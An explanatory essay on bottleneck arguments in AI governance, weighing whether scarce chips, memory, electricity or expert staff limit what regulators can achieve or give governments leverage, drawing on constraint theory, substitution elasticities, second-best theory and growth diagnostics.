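# Bottleneck arguments in AI governance: when a single binding constraint limits what institutions can do

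## What is a bottleneck argument about AI governance?

A bottleneck argument is a claim that one scarce input limits a result so tightly that changing anything else makes little difference. In debates about AI governance (the laws, agencies, standards and agreements through which people try to steer artificial intelligence), that input is usually advanced chips and sometimes expert staff. Some people conclude from such a shortage that even a well-designed regulator or treaty will achieve little until the shortage eases, while others conclude that whoever controls the scarce input can use it to govern AI.

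Elly Rostoum combines the two in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. "Compute is the binding constraint on frontier capability," Rostoum writes. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, and frontier capability is what the most advanced systems can do. In the same sentence, Rostoum says the policy levers that matter most are energy permits, power lines, chip packaging, memory supply and export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. Rostoum considers these more important to the strategic competition over frontier AI than debates about model outputs, liability and voluntary safety commitments.

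These claims need different kinds of evidence, and calling a constraint "binding" means little without naming the outcome it limits. The claim that compute limits capability is about production. If it is true, a government that wants more capable AI at home has good reason to speed up power connections. The case for export controls also requires that the United States can refuse chips to a rival who cannot get them elsewhere. The low ranking for liability makes sense only if the goal is capability, because liability rules are meant to compensate people harmed by an AI system and to make its developer more careful, and extra chips do neither.

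It also matters whose work the shortage holds back. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) once described the prevailing view that compute is the key bottleneck on AI progress and "therefore" a convenient lever for policymakers. CSET disagreed, partly because of its survey of more than 400 AI researchers, and thought talent was probably the bigger constraint for most of them. That may well have been right about most researchers and still a poor guide to the few companies at the frontier. CSET also thought that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing, but later evidence counts against this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

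### The limiting argument and the leverage argument

A binding constraint is the limit that currently holds a result down: relaxing it improves the result, while relaxing other limits does little. The other inputs have slack, meaning unused room. Suppose a parliament gives an AI regulator sweeping powers to inspect models before release, and the regulator employs three people who know how to test one. Doubling its legal powers would probably change very little. Spelled out, the limiting argument is this:

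1. A result, such as thorough testing of new models, needs input X as well as a suitable institution.
2. X is the binding constraint on that result at present.
3. Nothing else can readily stand in for X.
4. The proposed reform neither supplies more X nor gets more out of the X there is.
5. Therefore the reform will do little for the result while X stays scarce.

The leverage argument starts from a different place. Leverage is the ability of an institution to change what others do by granting, refusing or watching access to something they need. When Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, Rostoum notes, officials deliberated over where the chips would sit, who would operate them and what obligations would come with access. The chips were a means of getting agreement on other things. In its usual form the argument goes:

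1. The people whose conduct an institution wants to change need input X.
2. X is scarce, and they have no ready way round it.
3. A few suppliers control X.
4. The institution has authority over those suppliers, and the practical means to grant, refuse or watch access.
5. Therefore the institution can govern that conduct through X.

The conclusion of a bottleneck argument is about what an institution can do, not whether it should do it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues stress this distinction in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they argue for governing AI through compute but also warn that doing so can infringe civil liberties and entrench the powerful.

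The two arguments favour opposite policies. Someone persuaded by the limiting argument wants to end the shortage, while someone persuaded by the leverage argument has a reason to keep others dependent and may be uneasy about new suppliers who would make chips too widely available. It is consistent to want abundant chips at home and scarce ones abroad, but each aim needs its own defence.

Neither argument implies the other, because an input can be scarce with nobody in control of it. Electricity for American data centres is an example. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, with roughly 2,600 gigawatts of capacity waiting in the queue. This shortage can badly hold back data centres, yet no company controls it. A local authority can refuse one project, but the developer can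 try another county. Lasers for data-centre equipment are a smaller case. Jacobs, in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*, quotes a manager at the chip designer Broadcom who sees a definite constraint in lasers, although several firms make them.

Control can also exist without scarcity. The same manager said that a few years ago he would have called the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, effectively infinite. It has since become a bottleneck because demand for AI chips surged. The clearest example is gallium, a metal that some chips need. It occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, the common ore of aluminium. Akimitsu estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, while yearly production is about 909 tonnes. But China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium. It put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales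 to the United States in 2024. These restrictions produced a shortage, and the price outside China rose sharply.

The word "scarce" in the leverage argument's second premise matters less than it seems to, because the argument needs buyers who depend on the supplier and have nowhere else to go. Scarcity can add to that dependence. *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* (Maruccia) relays a report that TSMC turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, and a supplier that is turning away its largest customers can demand tough terms from any buyer. But scarcity comes and goes faster than control does. In April 2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that frontier developers were worried they had bought too little compute, only months after talk of an AI bubble had suggested they were buying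 too much.

### Who sits where in the chip supply chain

"Compute" is shorthand for the output of a long chain of companies. The steps below run from the machines that make chips to the firms that rent out the chips. Most of the shares come from Akimitsu and are as of July 2026. The foundry revenue share comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The memory shares are Counterpoint Research figures for the second quarter of 2026, reported by SamMobile (2026). The data-centre share is an Epoch AI estimate for the end of 2025.

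| Step | What it provides | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker |
| Foundries | Factories that make processors to other firms' designs | TSMC, 72.5% of foundry revenue; Taiwan, 92% of leading-edge production |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron most of the rest |
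| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one working unit | TSMC, about 90% |
| Finished AI chips | The accelerators that data centres buy | Nvidia, about 86% |
| Data centres | Buildings full of chips, with power and cooling | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of AI compute |
| Cloud rental | Computing power for hire over a network | The three largest firms, 63% of the market |

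Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, to compare how concentrated the steps are. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, which is as concentrated as a market split between 2.4 equal firms. Cloud infrastructure scores only 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms. Control is generally tightest at the steps furthest from the user, and most people don't think about those steps when they worry about AI companies having too much power.

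Market share is an imperfect guide to power, though. A chokepoint is a step that many actors depend on, that few control and that is hard to go around, and the last condition depends on factors that market share doesn't measure. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists several: the cost of switching, the stocks buyers hold, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity. A rival chip may be available, but a company that switches to it may have to rewrite its software and retrain its engineers. Time is a large part of the current shortage. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years, because new factory space has to be built and equipped first.

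The chain also explains the confusing contrast between compute and memory in the public debate. An AI chip is of little use without its memory, so a memory shortage is a specific kind of compute shortage, even though the headline of Chuang (2026), *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, sets the two against each other. Which component is short matters a good deal for policy, because money for new foundries will not produce many more AI chips if memory is what is missing.

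AI developers don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its central estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together these five developers used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A rule about who may buy chips therefore applies to those firms, and a government that wants to reach the developers themselves has to consider rental contracts.

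### Expert talent and institutional design

Expert talent, the other input that people call a bottleneck, includes two groups. Builders are the researchers and engineers who design and train AI systems. Overseers test, audit and regulate those systems, and may work for a regulator, a standards body, an outside evaluator or a developer's own safety team. CSET's finding about talent concerned builders, so we can't infer from it whether regulators can hire.

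A shortage of people who build AI slows its development, but a shortage of people who oversee it means fewer people check the work while development continues at the same speed. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might welcome the first shortage and worry about the second. The two groups overlap, since a person who can train a large model can often test one, and a company's new recruit may be the expert a regulator failed to hire.

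Institutional design means choosing the powers, membership, rules, funding and procedures of an institution, such as a national regulator, an export-licensing office or an international agency. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 4,500 organisations, after filtering, that includes public bodies and standards organisations as well as chip makers and AI developers. This picture is useful because regulators depend on others for people and information, just as developers depend on others for chips.

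Some versions of the limiting argument are weaker because funding is one of the things a designer chooses. If a regulator cannot recruit because civil-service pay is too low, a reform that raises its staff's pay directly addresses the shortage, and the fourth premise is false. The argument is strongest against reforms that rearrange powers and committees without changing staff or equipment.

### Where the idea came from

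The limiting argument has its best-known modern source in factory management. In 1984 the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt published *The Goal*, a novel about a plant manager who learns to schedule production around its slowest step. *Eliyahu Goldratt*, by Ebbeler, Hardcopf and Dixon, describes the method that grew from the novel, the theory of constraints. Managers find the constraint, get as much as they can out of it, fit everything else around it, expand it, and then start again, because by then something else has usually become the limit. In this account the constraint can be a machine, a policy or a rule. People who make bottleneck arguments about AI tend to forget the last two. A bad licensing procedure can be the constraint, and in that case redesigning the institution is the right response.

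Economists applied similar reasoning to poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to the long lists of reforms that advisers were giving governments. They argued that governments have limited administrative capacity and political capital, and should use them on the reforms that would raise growth the most. Those reforms don't always target the biggest distortion. If firms have no wish to invest, for example, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth. An AI regulator with a long list of new duties and a small staff faces the same problem.

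The leverage argument comes from the study of economic coercion. Akimitsu traces it to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, extended the idea from pairs of trading countries to whole networks. Money and information tend to flow through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT is powerful because banks find it hard to do without, even if messages are not scarce.

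Authority over a network's hub did not always let a state cut others off. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both monitor financial messages and exclude others from the messaging system. The United States also had authority over the internet's central companies and could make them hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it order them to cut off other countries.

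## When does one shortage limit the whole result?

One shortage limits the whole result completely when inputs work only in fixed proportions, so that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. The formula for this case is

output = min(a, b, c)

where a, b and c are the amounts of output that each input could support if the others were unlimited, and min means the smallest of the three.

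Suppose 400 AI systems need a thorough examination every year. The regulator employs 20 examiners who can each complete 5 examinations a year, so its staff can handle 100. It has enough testing equipment for 130, and the law lets it order examinations of only 250 systems. The smallest of these limits determines how many systems it can examine each year, which is min(250, 100, 130) = 100. If parliament extends the law to all 400 systems, the regulator can still examine only 100. Hiring ten more examiners would raise staff capacity to 150, but the regulator could examine only 130 systems because equipment would then be the limit. Six more examiners would be enough to reach that number.

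The shadow price of an input is how much the result would improve with one more unit of it. At the start, an examiner has a shadow price of five examinations a year. The shadow prices of equipment and of wider legal powers are zero, as they are for every slack input, because raising one of the larger numbers doesn't change the minimum. After ten recruits, another examiner adds nothing, while equipment for one more examination adds one. With exactly 26 examiners, staff and equipment run out together, and the regulator needs more of both to complete more examinations.

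A shadow price measures the effect of a small change from the present position. The shadow price of an examiner is five examinations, so multiplying it by ten recruits would predict 50 more examinations, but the regulator would get only 30.

### The theory of constraints

Applied to the regulator, the five steps of Goldratt's theory of constraints look like this:

1. Find the constraint, which here is examiners' time.
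2. Get as much as possible out of it. If assistants take over the report-writing and each examiner can then do six examinations, the total rises to 120 with no new examiners. The regulator can also examine the most worrying systems first.
3. Fit everything else around it. A legal department that orders 250 examinations a year only builds up a backlog. It would do better to order roughly what the examiners can handle and have the paperwork ready, so that no examiner sits waiting for documents.
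4. Expand it, by recruiting. In *The Goal*, the managers bring an obsolete machine back into use. It looks like a step backwards, but any extra capacity at the constraint raises the output of the whole plant.
5. Go back to the beginning.

Goldratt attached a warning about inertia to the last step. For example, a cap on examination orders makes sense while examiners are scarce, but if the regulator keeps the cap after hiring more examiners, the cap may become the new constraint.

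Recruitment is the fourth step, after two that are usually cheaper, so a shortage of experts is not in itself a reason to wait for more. Goldratt also thought that only a few constraints limit a system at any one time. That is plausible for a production line, where every item has to pass through every machine, but less so where people can find another way to do the work.

### When one input can partly replace another

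Few institutions are as rigid as the min function. Software can do some of an examiner's work, and a good examiner can manage with less equipment. Economists often describe the range of possibilities with the constant-elasticity function:

F = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is output, and K and L are the amounts of two equally weighted inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at σ = 1, but F approaches √(KL) as σ approaches 1.

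If K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100, output starts at 1 for every value of σ, but its final level varies greatly with σ.

| σ | F when L reaches 100 | Highest F that any amount of L can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | about 30 | No limit |

The strict bottleneck, where σ is close to 0, is the extreme case. A σ of 0.5 is nearly as bad, since a hundredfold increase in L only doubles output. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how far increasing L alone can raise output, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. The harm from a shortage of one input therefore depends on how far the elasticity, σ, is below 1. Showing that two inputs are complements, meaning that people need them together, isn't enough to establish how harmful a shortage would be.

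How much one shortage limits the result also depends on how unequal the supplies are. When K is 1 and L is 100, a little more K is worth 10,000 times as much as the same small addition to L if σ is 0.5, but only 10 times as much if σ is 2. When K and L are equal, a little more of either is worth the same at every value of σ. A severe bottleneck therefore requires both a low elasticity and very unequal supplies. Outside the strict case, more of the plentiful input always helps a little, so slack is a matter of degree.

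The elasticity usually rises with time as people adapt, so a shortage that seems absolute this year may be less limiting over ten years. A regulator that loses half its examiners in March can't replace them with software by April, but in three years it might automate the routine tests, train staff from other departments or contract the work out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model a version of this for whole industries. If the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed, capital replaces labour only as easily as one task replaces another, which in their model is not very easily. The elasticity between capital and labour is higher once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

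### Weak links and growth with AI

Charles Jones has spent much of 2026 applying the same logic to how fast economies will grow as AI improves. He calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked, which destroyed the shuttle although its other parts worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the accident, built a model of economic development in which one badly done task can ruin the value of the rest.

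Jones and Tonetti treat an economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. They then ask how much richer people would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of national income, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Infinite software would therefore make the country about 1 percent richer at σ = 0.3, and 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by only 18 percent, because people would still have to do everything else at the old pace. (With s at one half, the same formula gives the ceilings in the table above.)

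These results are very sensitive to σ. For the same third of the economy, the gain is 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 238 percent at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti defend their low figure with published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7 and which they treat as an upper limit for σ. They also note that the share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now holds around 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. A low elasticity would explain the fall, because the price of a plentiful input then drops faster than its quantity grows. This is decent evidence about past computers, but weaker evidence about AI systems, which may do the tasks that those computers left to people.

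The model's forecasts depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 will be just 13 percent above their existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last weak links. If machines can never do 5 percent of the tasks, perfect machines for the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the tasks machines can't do.

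Critics mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute how long the links will stay weak. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Coey adds that AI may become a kind of digital worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly relieve the labour shortage. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 percent in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

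Coey's point about incentives applies well beyond economic growth. A high shadow price rewards whoever relieves the shortage. If examiners are scarce enough, somebody will probably try to sell regulators an automated test. But the reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, and regulators can't use a test that nobody trusts.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An economy needs to improve nearly all its links to grow much faster, while a criminal with a very capable AI system needs to break only one, such as the security of a virology laboratory. Similarly, a regulator that examines 399 out of 400 systems may still miss the dangerous one.

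### When fixing one problem makes things worse

In all the formulas so far, more of an input either raises output or leaves it unchanged. But according to the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, removing one obstacle to a society's best possible arrangement may leave people worse off if other obstacles can't be removed.

*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) reproduces Lancaster's own example of an economy with three sectors. One is competitive, the second is a monopoly that nobody can change, and the third is a monopoly that the government regulates. Lancaster found that the regulated firm should generally charge more than the cost of producing one more unit, which is the price the textbook rule recommends. When the two monopolies sell similar products, the reason is that the unregulated monopoly's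 high price already drives away too many customers, and a very low price at the regulated firm would draw away still more.

In an example from Hausmann and colleagues, a country has tariffs on a finished good, such as cars, and on a material used to make it, such as steel. Cutting the steel tariff has the direct benefit of making steel cheaper. But it also makes car production more profitable, when the tariff on cars has already led the country to make too many of them. If the distortion in cars is bad enough, the reform leaves the country worse off. More generally, Hausmann and colleagues write the total effect of reducing a distortion as the direct benefit, which is its shadow price, plus or minus the effects on all the other distortions. Those side effects are very hard to work out in advance, which is another reason to start with the most binding constraint, since side effects are less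 likely to cancel a large gain than a small one.

An AI regulator could have the same problem. Suppose developers can't release a system until it passes an examination, but the examinations miss many dangerous faults and there is a long queue for them. Hiring more examiners of the same quality would shorten the queue, so systems with undetected faults would reach the public sooner. The regulator would complete more examinations, but safety would fall because the delay had been partly making up for the poor examinations.

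Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, takes the theorem to rule out nearly all general recipes for partial reform, whatever the reformer is trying to maximise. Reformers need to know how the particular parts interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that officials who don't know in which direction to depart from the ideal rule should follow it, because a mistaken departure does more harm than an equally large correct one does good. Lipsey replied that real officials don't start from the ideal, so by Ng's reasoning they should stay wherever they are. Even that conclusion depends on an assumption about how losses grow that often fails. Lipsey's argument seems stronger, and it makes copying a successful regulator from another country harder to justify. In *Second-best Institutions* (2008), Rodrik also warned against relying on best practice when reforming institutions.

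Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem concerns only things that trade off against each other and whose values interact. Where they don't interact, the best available choice for one can stay the same when another goes wrong. The theorem also doesn't show that moving closer to an ideal is usually a mistake. In the example of the queue, examinations that caught more faults would make people safer even if the queue stayed as long as it is, but shortening the queue without improving the examinations could be dangerous.

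### What the limiting argument needs

Shadow prices and elasticities make the premises of the limiting argument more exact. X is binding if it is much scarcer, relative to what the result needs, than whatever the reform supplies. Nothing can readily replace X if the elasticity of substitution, σ, between X and what the reform supplies is well below 1 over the period in question. The reform must also leave the amount of X, and the output from each unit of it, roughly unchanged. Finally, the reform must have no other way of improving the result, a premise that the usual form of the argument leaves out.

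When all these conditions hold, the argument is very strong. At σ = 0.5, with K at 1 and L already at 100, doubling L raises output by only half a percent. But at the same elasticity, doubling L raises output by a third if K and L both start at 1. Showing that a regulator needs both staff and legal powers is therefore not enough to show that new powers would be wasted.

The condition about output per unit of X is probably the easiest to overlook, because critics of a reform tend to treat "legal powers" as a single input. Some powers widen the list of systems a regulator may examine, which doesn't help an overstretched staff, but others save staff time. If a new law required developers to run standard tests and hand over full documentation in advance, each examiner might manage 6.5 examinations a year instead of 5. Twenty examiners would then complete 130 a year instead of 100, the same gain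 as from hiring six more at the old rate.

The argument also fails when the result people care about doesn't depend on X alone. A heavy fine for releasing a dangerous system may make developers more careful with all 400 systems, including the 300 that nobody examines. The public would then be safer even though the number of examinations stays at 100.

Even a sound limiting argument doesn't establish how much supplying X would help. That depends on how far the result can rise before another constraint limits it, which in the original example was only 30 examinations.

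Timing also matters, because some constraints take longer to relax than others. Suppose the regulator can recruit staff and buy equipment for 300 examinations a year within two years, while changing the law takes three. The legal limit of 250 systems has a shadow price of zero today, but in two years it will be the binding constraint, and lifting it will allow 50 more examinations a year. If parliament waits until the limit binds before it starts to change the law, the regulator will lose those 50 examinations a year for three years.

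## How can anyone tell which constraint is binding?

Unlike the imaginary regulator, real institutions rarely have exact figures for their staff, equipment and legal powers. Nobody publishes shadow prices either, so people have to infer which constraint is binding from prices, queues and how buyers behave. The most developed method for this is growth diagnostics, which Hausmann and colleagues proposed in 2005 to help poor countries choose reforms.

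### A decision tree and four tests

The method is a decision tree. An economist starts with a country where firms invest too little and asks why. Projects may earn little, investors may not be able to keep enough of what the projects earn, or financing may cost too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions. If projects earn little, for example, the cause may be bad roads, unskilled workers or poor access to foreign technology. At each fork the economist looks for evidence that rules out a branch, so they don't have to study every problem the country has.

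Around 2000, Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings, poorly schooled workers and slow growth despite large reforms. But Brazil paid more than 30 percent in real overnight interest in 1998 and had borrowed so much abroad that lenders feared it would go bankrupt. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks lent to firms in neighboring countries because they had more money than local borrowers wanted. When remittances to El Salvador rose sharply, domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment didn't rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings limited growth in Brazil, while a lack of profitable projects limited it in El Salvador.

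The 2005 paper didn't spell out how to choose between branches. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, took up that problem, and Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, sums up their answer in four tests. A constraint is likely to be binding if:

1. **Its shadow price is high.** Schooling raised people's pay in Brazil by about as much as anywhere in Latin America, so educated workers were probably scarce there. In El Salvador the gain was below the regional average.
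2. **The result moves when the constraint moves.** Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Ghana, where schooling expanded after 1970 while income per person stagnated, with Thailand, where schooling grew less and income soared. A lack of schooling was probably not the main thing holding Ghana back.
3. **People try to get around it.** Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of firms that find their own ways to enforce contracts, which suggests that the courts are failing them.
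4. **Those who need the input least do best.** Camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses don't, so water is probably what limits animal life there. The illustration is Hausmann's, and Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, quotes it.

No single test is decisive. The 2008 guide treats each result as evidence that should make an analyst more or less confident that a constraint is binding, depending on how often the same symptom appears when it isn't.

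### Memory, power and chips in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 memory makers were moving production from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones, to the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes a rise of about 50 percent in DRAM costs in the last quarter of that year largely to this shift. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 percent for the following quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers* reports that the price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026.

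Memory clearly passes the price test. If anything, average prices understate the scarcity, because the shadow price is the value of one more unit. Taiwan's United Daily News, reporting on TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026, notes that long-term contracts cap what some sellers can charge for server memory. A buyer who wants more than the contract provides may have to pay much more for it.

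TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will rise by half in 2027. These forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory and flash storage would fall by about 9 percent that year.

Power also passes the price test. In *The Goal*, a 2026 note for the energy-data firm Enverus named after Goldratt's novel, Nieboer puts raw land for data centres at $75,000 an acre and land with a working power supply at $1.67 million. Part of that difference pays for permits and the risk of failure, since only 5 percent of the parcels that enter the approval process end up with power. The cost of building large gas-fired plants is also rising, from $0.9 million a megawatt in 2023 towards $2.4 million by 2027.

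Chips meet the test for a binding constraint. Nieboer reports that owners of old AI chips are renting them out for more than they originally charged. Nvidia alone has about 60 percent of the world's 2026 and 2027 capacity for CoWoS, a type of advanced chip packaging.

The price test shows that all three inputs are scarce, but it doesn't rank them, because a price per acre can't be compared with a price per memory chip. It is more useful to compare how much more AI computing a company would get by spending another million dollars on each input, but a company that can buy all of them freely will adjust its spending until the answer is roughly the same for each. Queues are more revealing because they show where money alone isn't enough. However, there are queues for everything here. The three HBM makers have sold their whole output for 2026, and a heavy-duty gas turbine ordered from GE Vernova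 now would arrive in 2031.

The second test, whether the result changes when the constraint does, is harder to apply. The supply of memory has barely grown, so nobody has yet seen what AI companies would do if they suddenly had much more of it. TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped rose by only about 4 percent.

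Ordinary server processors provided a small natural experiment in late 2026. When they became easier to get, cloud companies and server makers ordered more memory to go with them, according to United Daily News. This suggests that a shortage of processors had been holding up some servers and that memory then became the limit. Memory makers couldn't fill all the new orders, partly because they were short of components and of capacity for packaging and testing.

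Nieboer uses similar reasoning to argue that chips are a tighter constraint than power. If power were the limit, new chips would pile up in warehouses with nowhere to plug them in, and Nieboer has seen no sign of this. Companies would also replace old chips quickly, since new ones do more work with the same electricity. Instead, the old ones are fetching higher rents. The rents are better evidence than the absence of stockpiles because they are harder to hide. Companies have little reason to advertise idle chips, so an outsider could easily miss them.

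People are trying to get around the power shortage. According to a summary by the Taiwanese financial site Anue, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects data centres to generate half of their new power themselves over the next few years, some of it with converted truck engines. Nieboer estimates that makers of fuel cells, piston engines and small turbines can supply about 25 gigawatts a year, while data centres add about 7.5.

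Companies wouldn't pay for their own generators if the grid could connect them promptly, so these figures show that grid connections bind. But if the generators work and there are enough of them, electricity as a whole binds much less, because builders have found a substitute for the grid. An analyst using this test has to check both whether people try to get around a constraint and whether they succeed. On-site engines and fuel cells often take 18 to 24 months, and they still need fuel and permits.

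Substitutes for memory seem weaker. United Daily News reports that some PC brands are considering an older type of graphics memory to save money and are fitting less storage in mainstream models. These changes make computers cheaper and usually worse, and they don't help anyone run a large AI model.

The camel test predicts that when an input is scarce, the users who need least of it will do best. The opposite has happened with memory chips. AI data centres, which are among the heaviest users of memory, are booming, while shipments of phones and PCs, which need far less memory each, fell by about 20 percent. This is because AI companies can outbid everyone else. Samsung made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026, largely from memory, while its phone business made a loss. The test works only between users with similar means, such as two cloud companies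 whose AI systems need different amounts of memory, and public figures for that comparison are hard to find.

The supply of chips, including their memory and packaging, probably limited the world's AI computing more than electricity did in 2026. The price evidence is strongest for memory. The evidence that memory limited production is even clearer for phone makers, because their output fell as memory became more expensive.

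### Different answers in the same year

Others looking at the same industry name different constraints. Rostoum, who names compute as the binding constraint, adds in the CEPA essay that electricity increasingly limits how much computing power the United States can use. Ellis, in *The global memory shortage*, says the constraint is "memory, not compute". eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) points to memory and packaging. According to Anue's summary, Patel sees memory as a bottleneck and electricity as the biggest physical limit on AI's growth.

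Much of this disagreement disappears once the claims are more specific. Ellis and eWeek mainly discuss ordinary companies that buy servers and cloud services, and a memory shortage affects these companies directly through prices and delivery times. Rostoum's point about electricity applies to one country. China's Huawei, by contrast, is short of advanced memory because of export controls. Even within the United States, Nieboer thinks the difficulty is getting electricity to the right site by the right date, rather than generating enough of it overall.

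Which constraint is binding depends just as much on the period being considered. Nieboer expects chips to become easier to get as factories expand, while delivering power becomes harder. Hausmann and colleagues saw a similar shift in the Dominican Republic, which grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms. Its weak institutions mattered little at first, but they did more harm as the economy grew, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. A company planning a data centre for 2031 may need to order its turbines now, even if chips limit it today.

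Some disagreements come from faulty reasoning, such as treating the slowest-growing input as the bottleneck. A calculator on a Stanford course page does this. Given yearly growth of 45 percent for chip production, 35 percent for networks, 28 percent for memory bandwidth and 15 percent for energy, it names energy. But the bottleneck is the input that can support the least output, and growth rates don't show which one that is. Suppose there is enough power for 200 data centres and enough chips for 100. If chips grow by 45 percent a year and power by 15 percent, chips will remain the limit for about three years. The slowest-growing input will eventually bind if growth rates stay the same, but it may have plenty of slack now. The page calls itself a teaching toy and warns that energy constraints vary greatly by region and that training and running AI systems face different bottlenecks.

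### Can almost anything look binding?

Economists who have used growth diagnostics complain that it often fails to produce priorities. The method is supposed to identify one or two critical constraints. But Mercer-Blackman, drawing on experience at the Asian Development Bank, writes in *Constraints to growth* that analysts can show almost every issue to be a major constraint in some context, and that nearly all developing countries have bad infrastructure, scarce skills and weak governance. *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach* (Felipe and Usui, 2008) likewise warns that using the method indiscriminately can lead to misguided conclusions.

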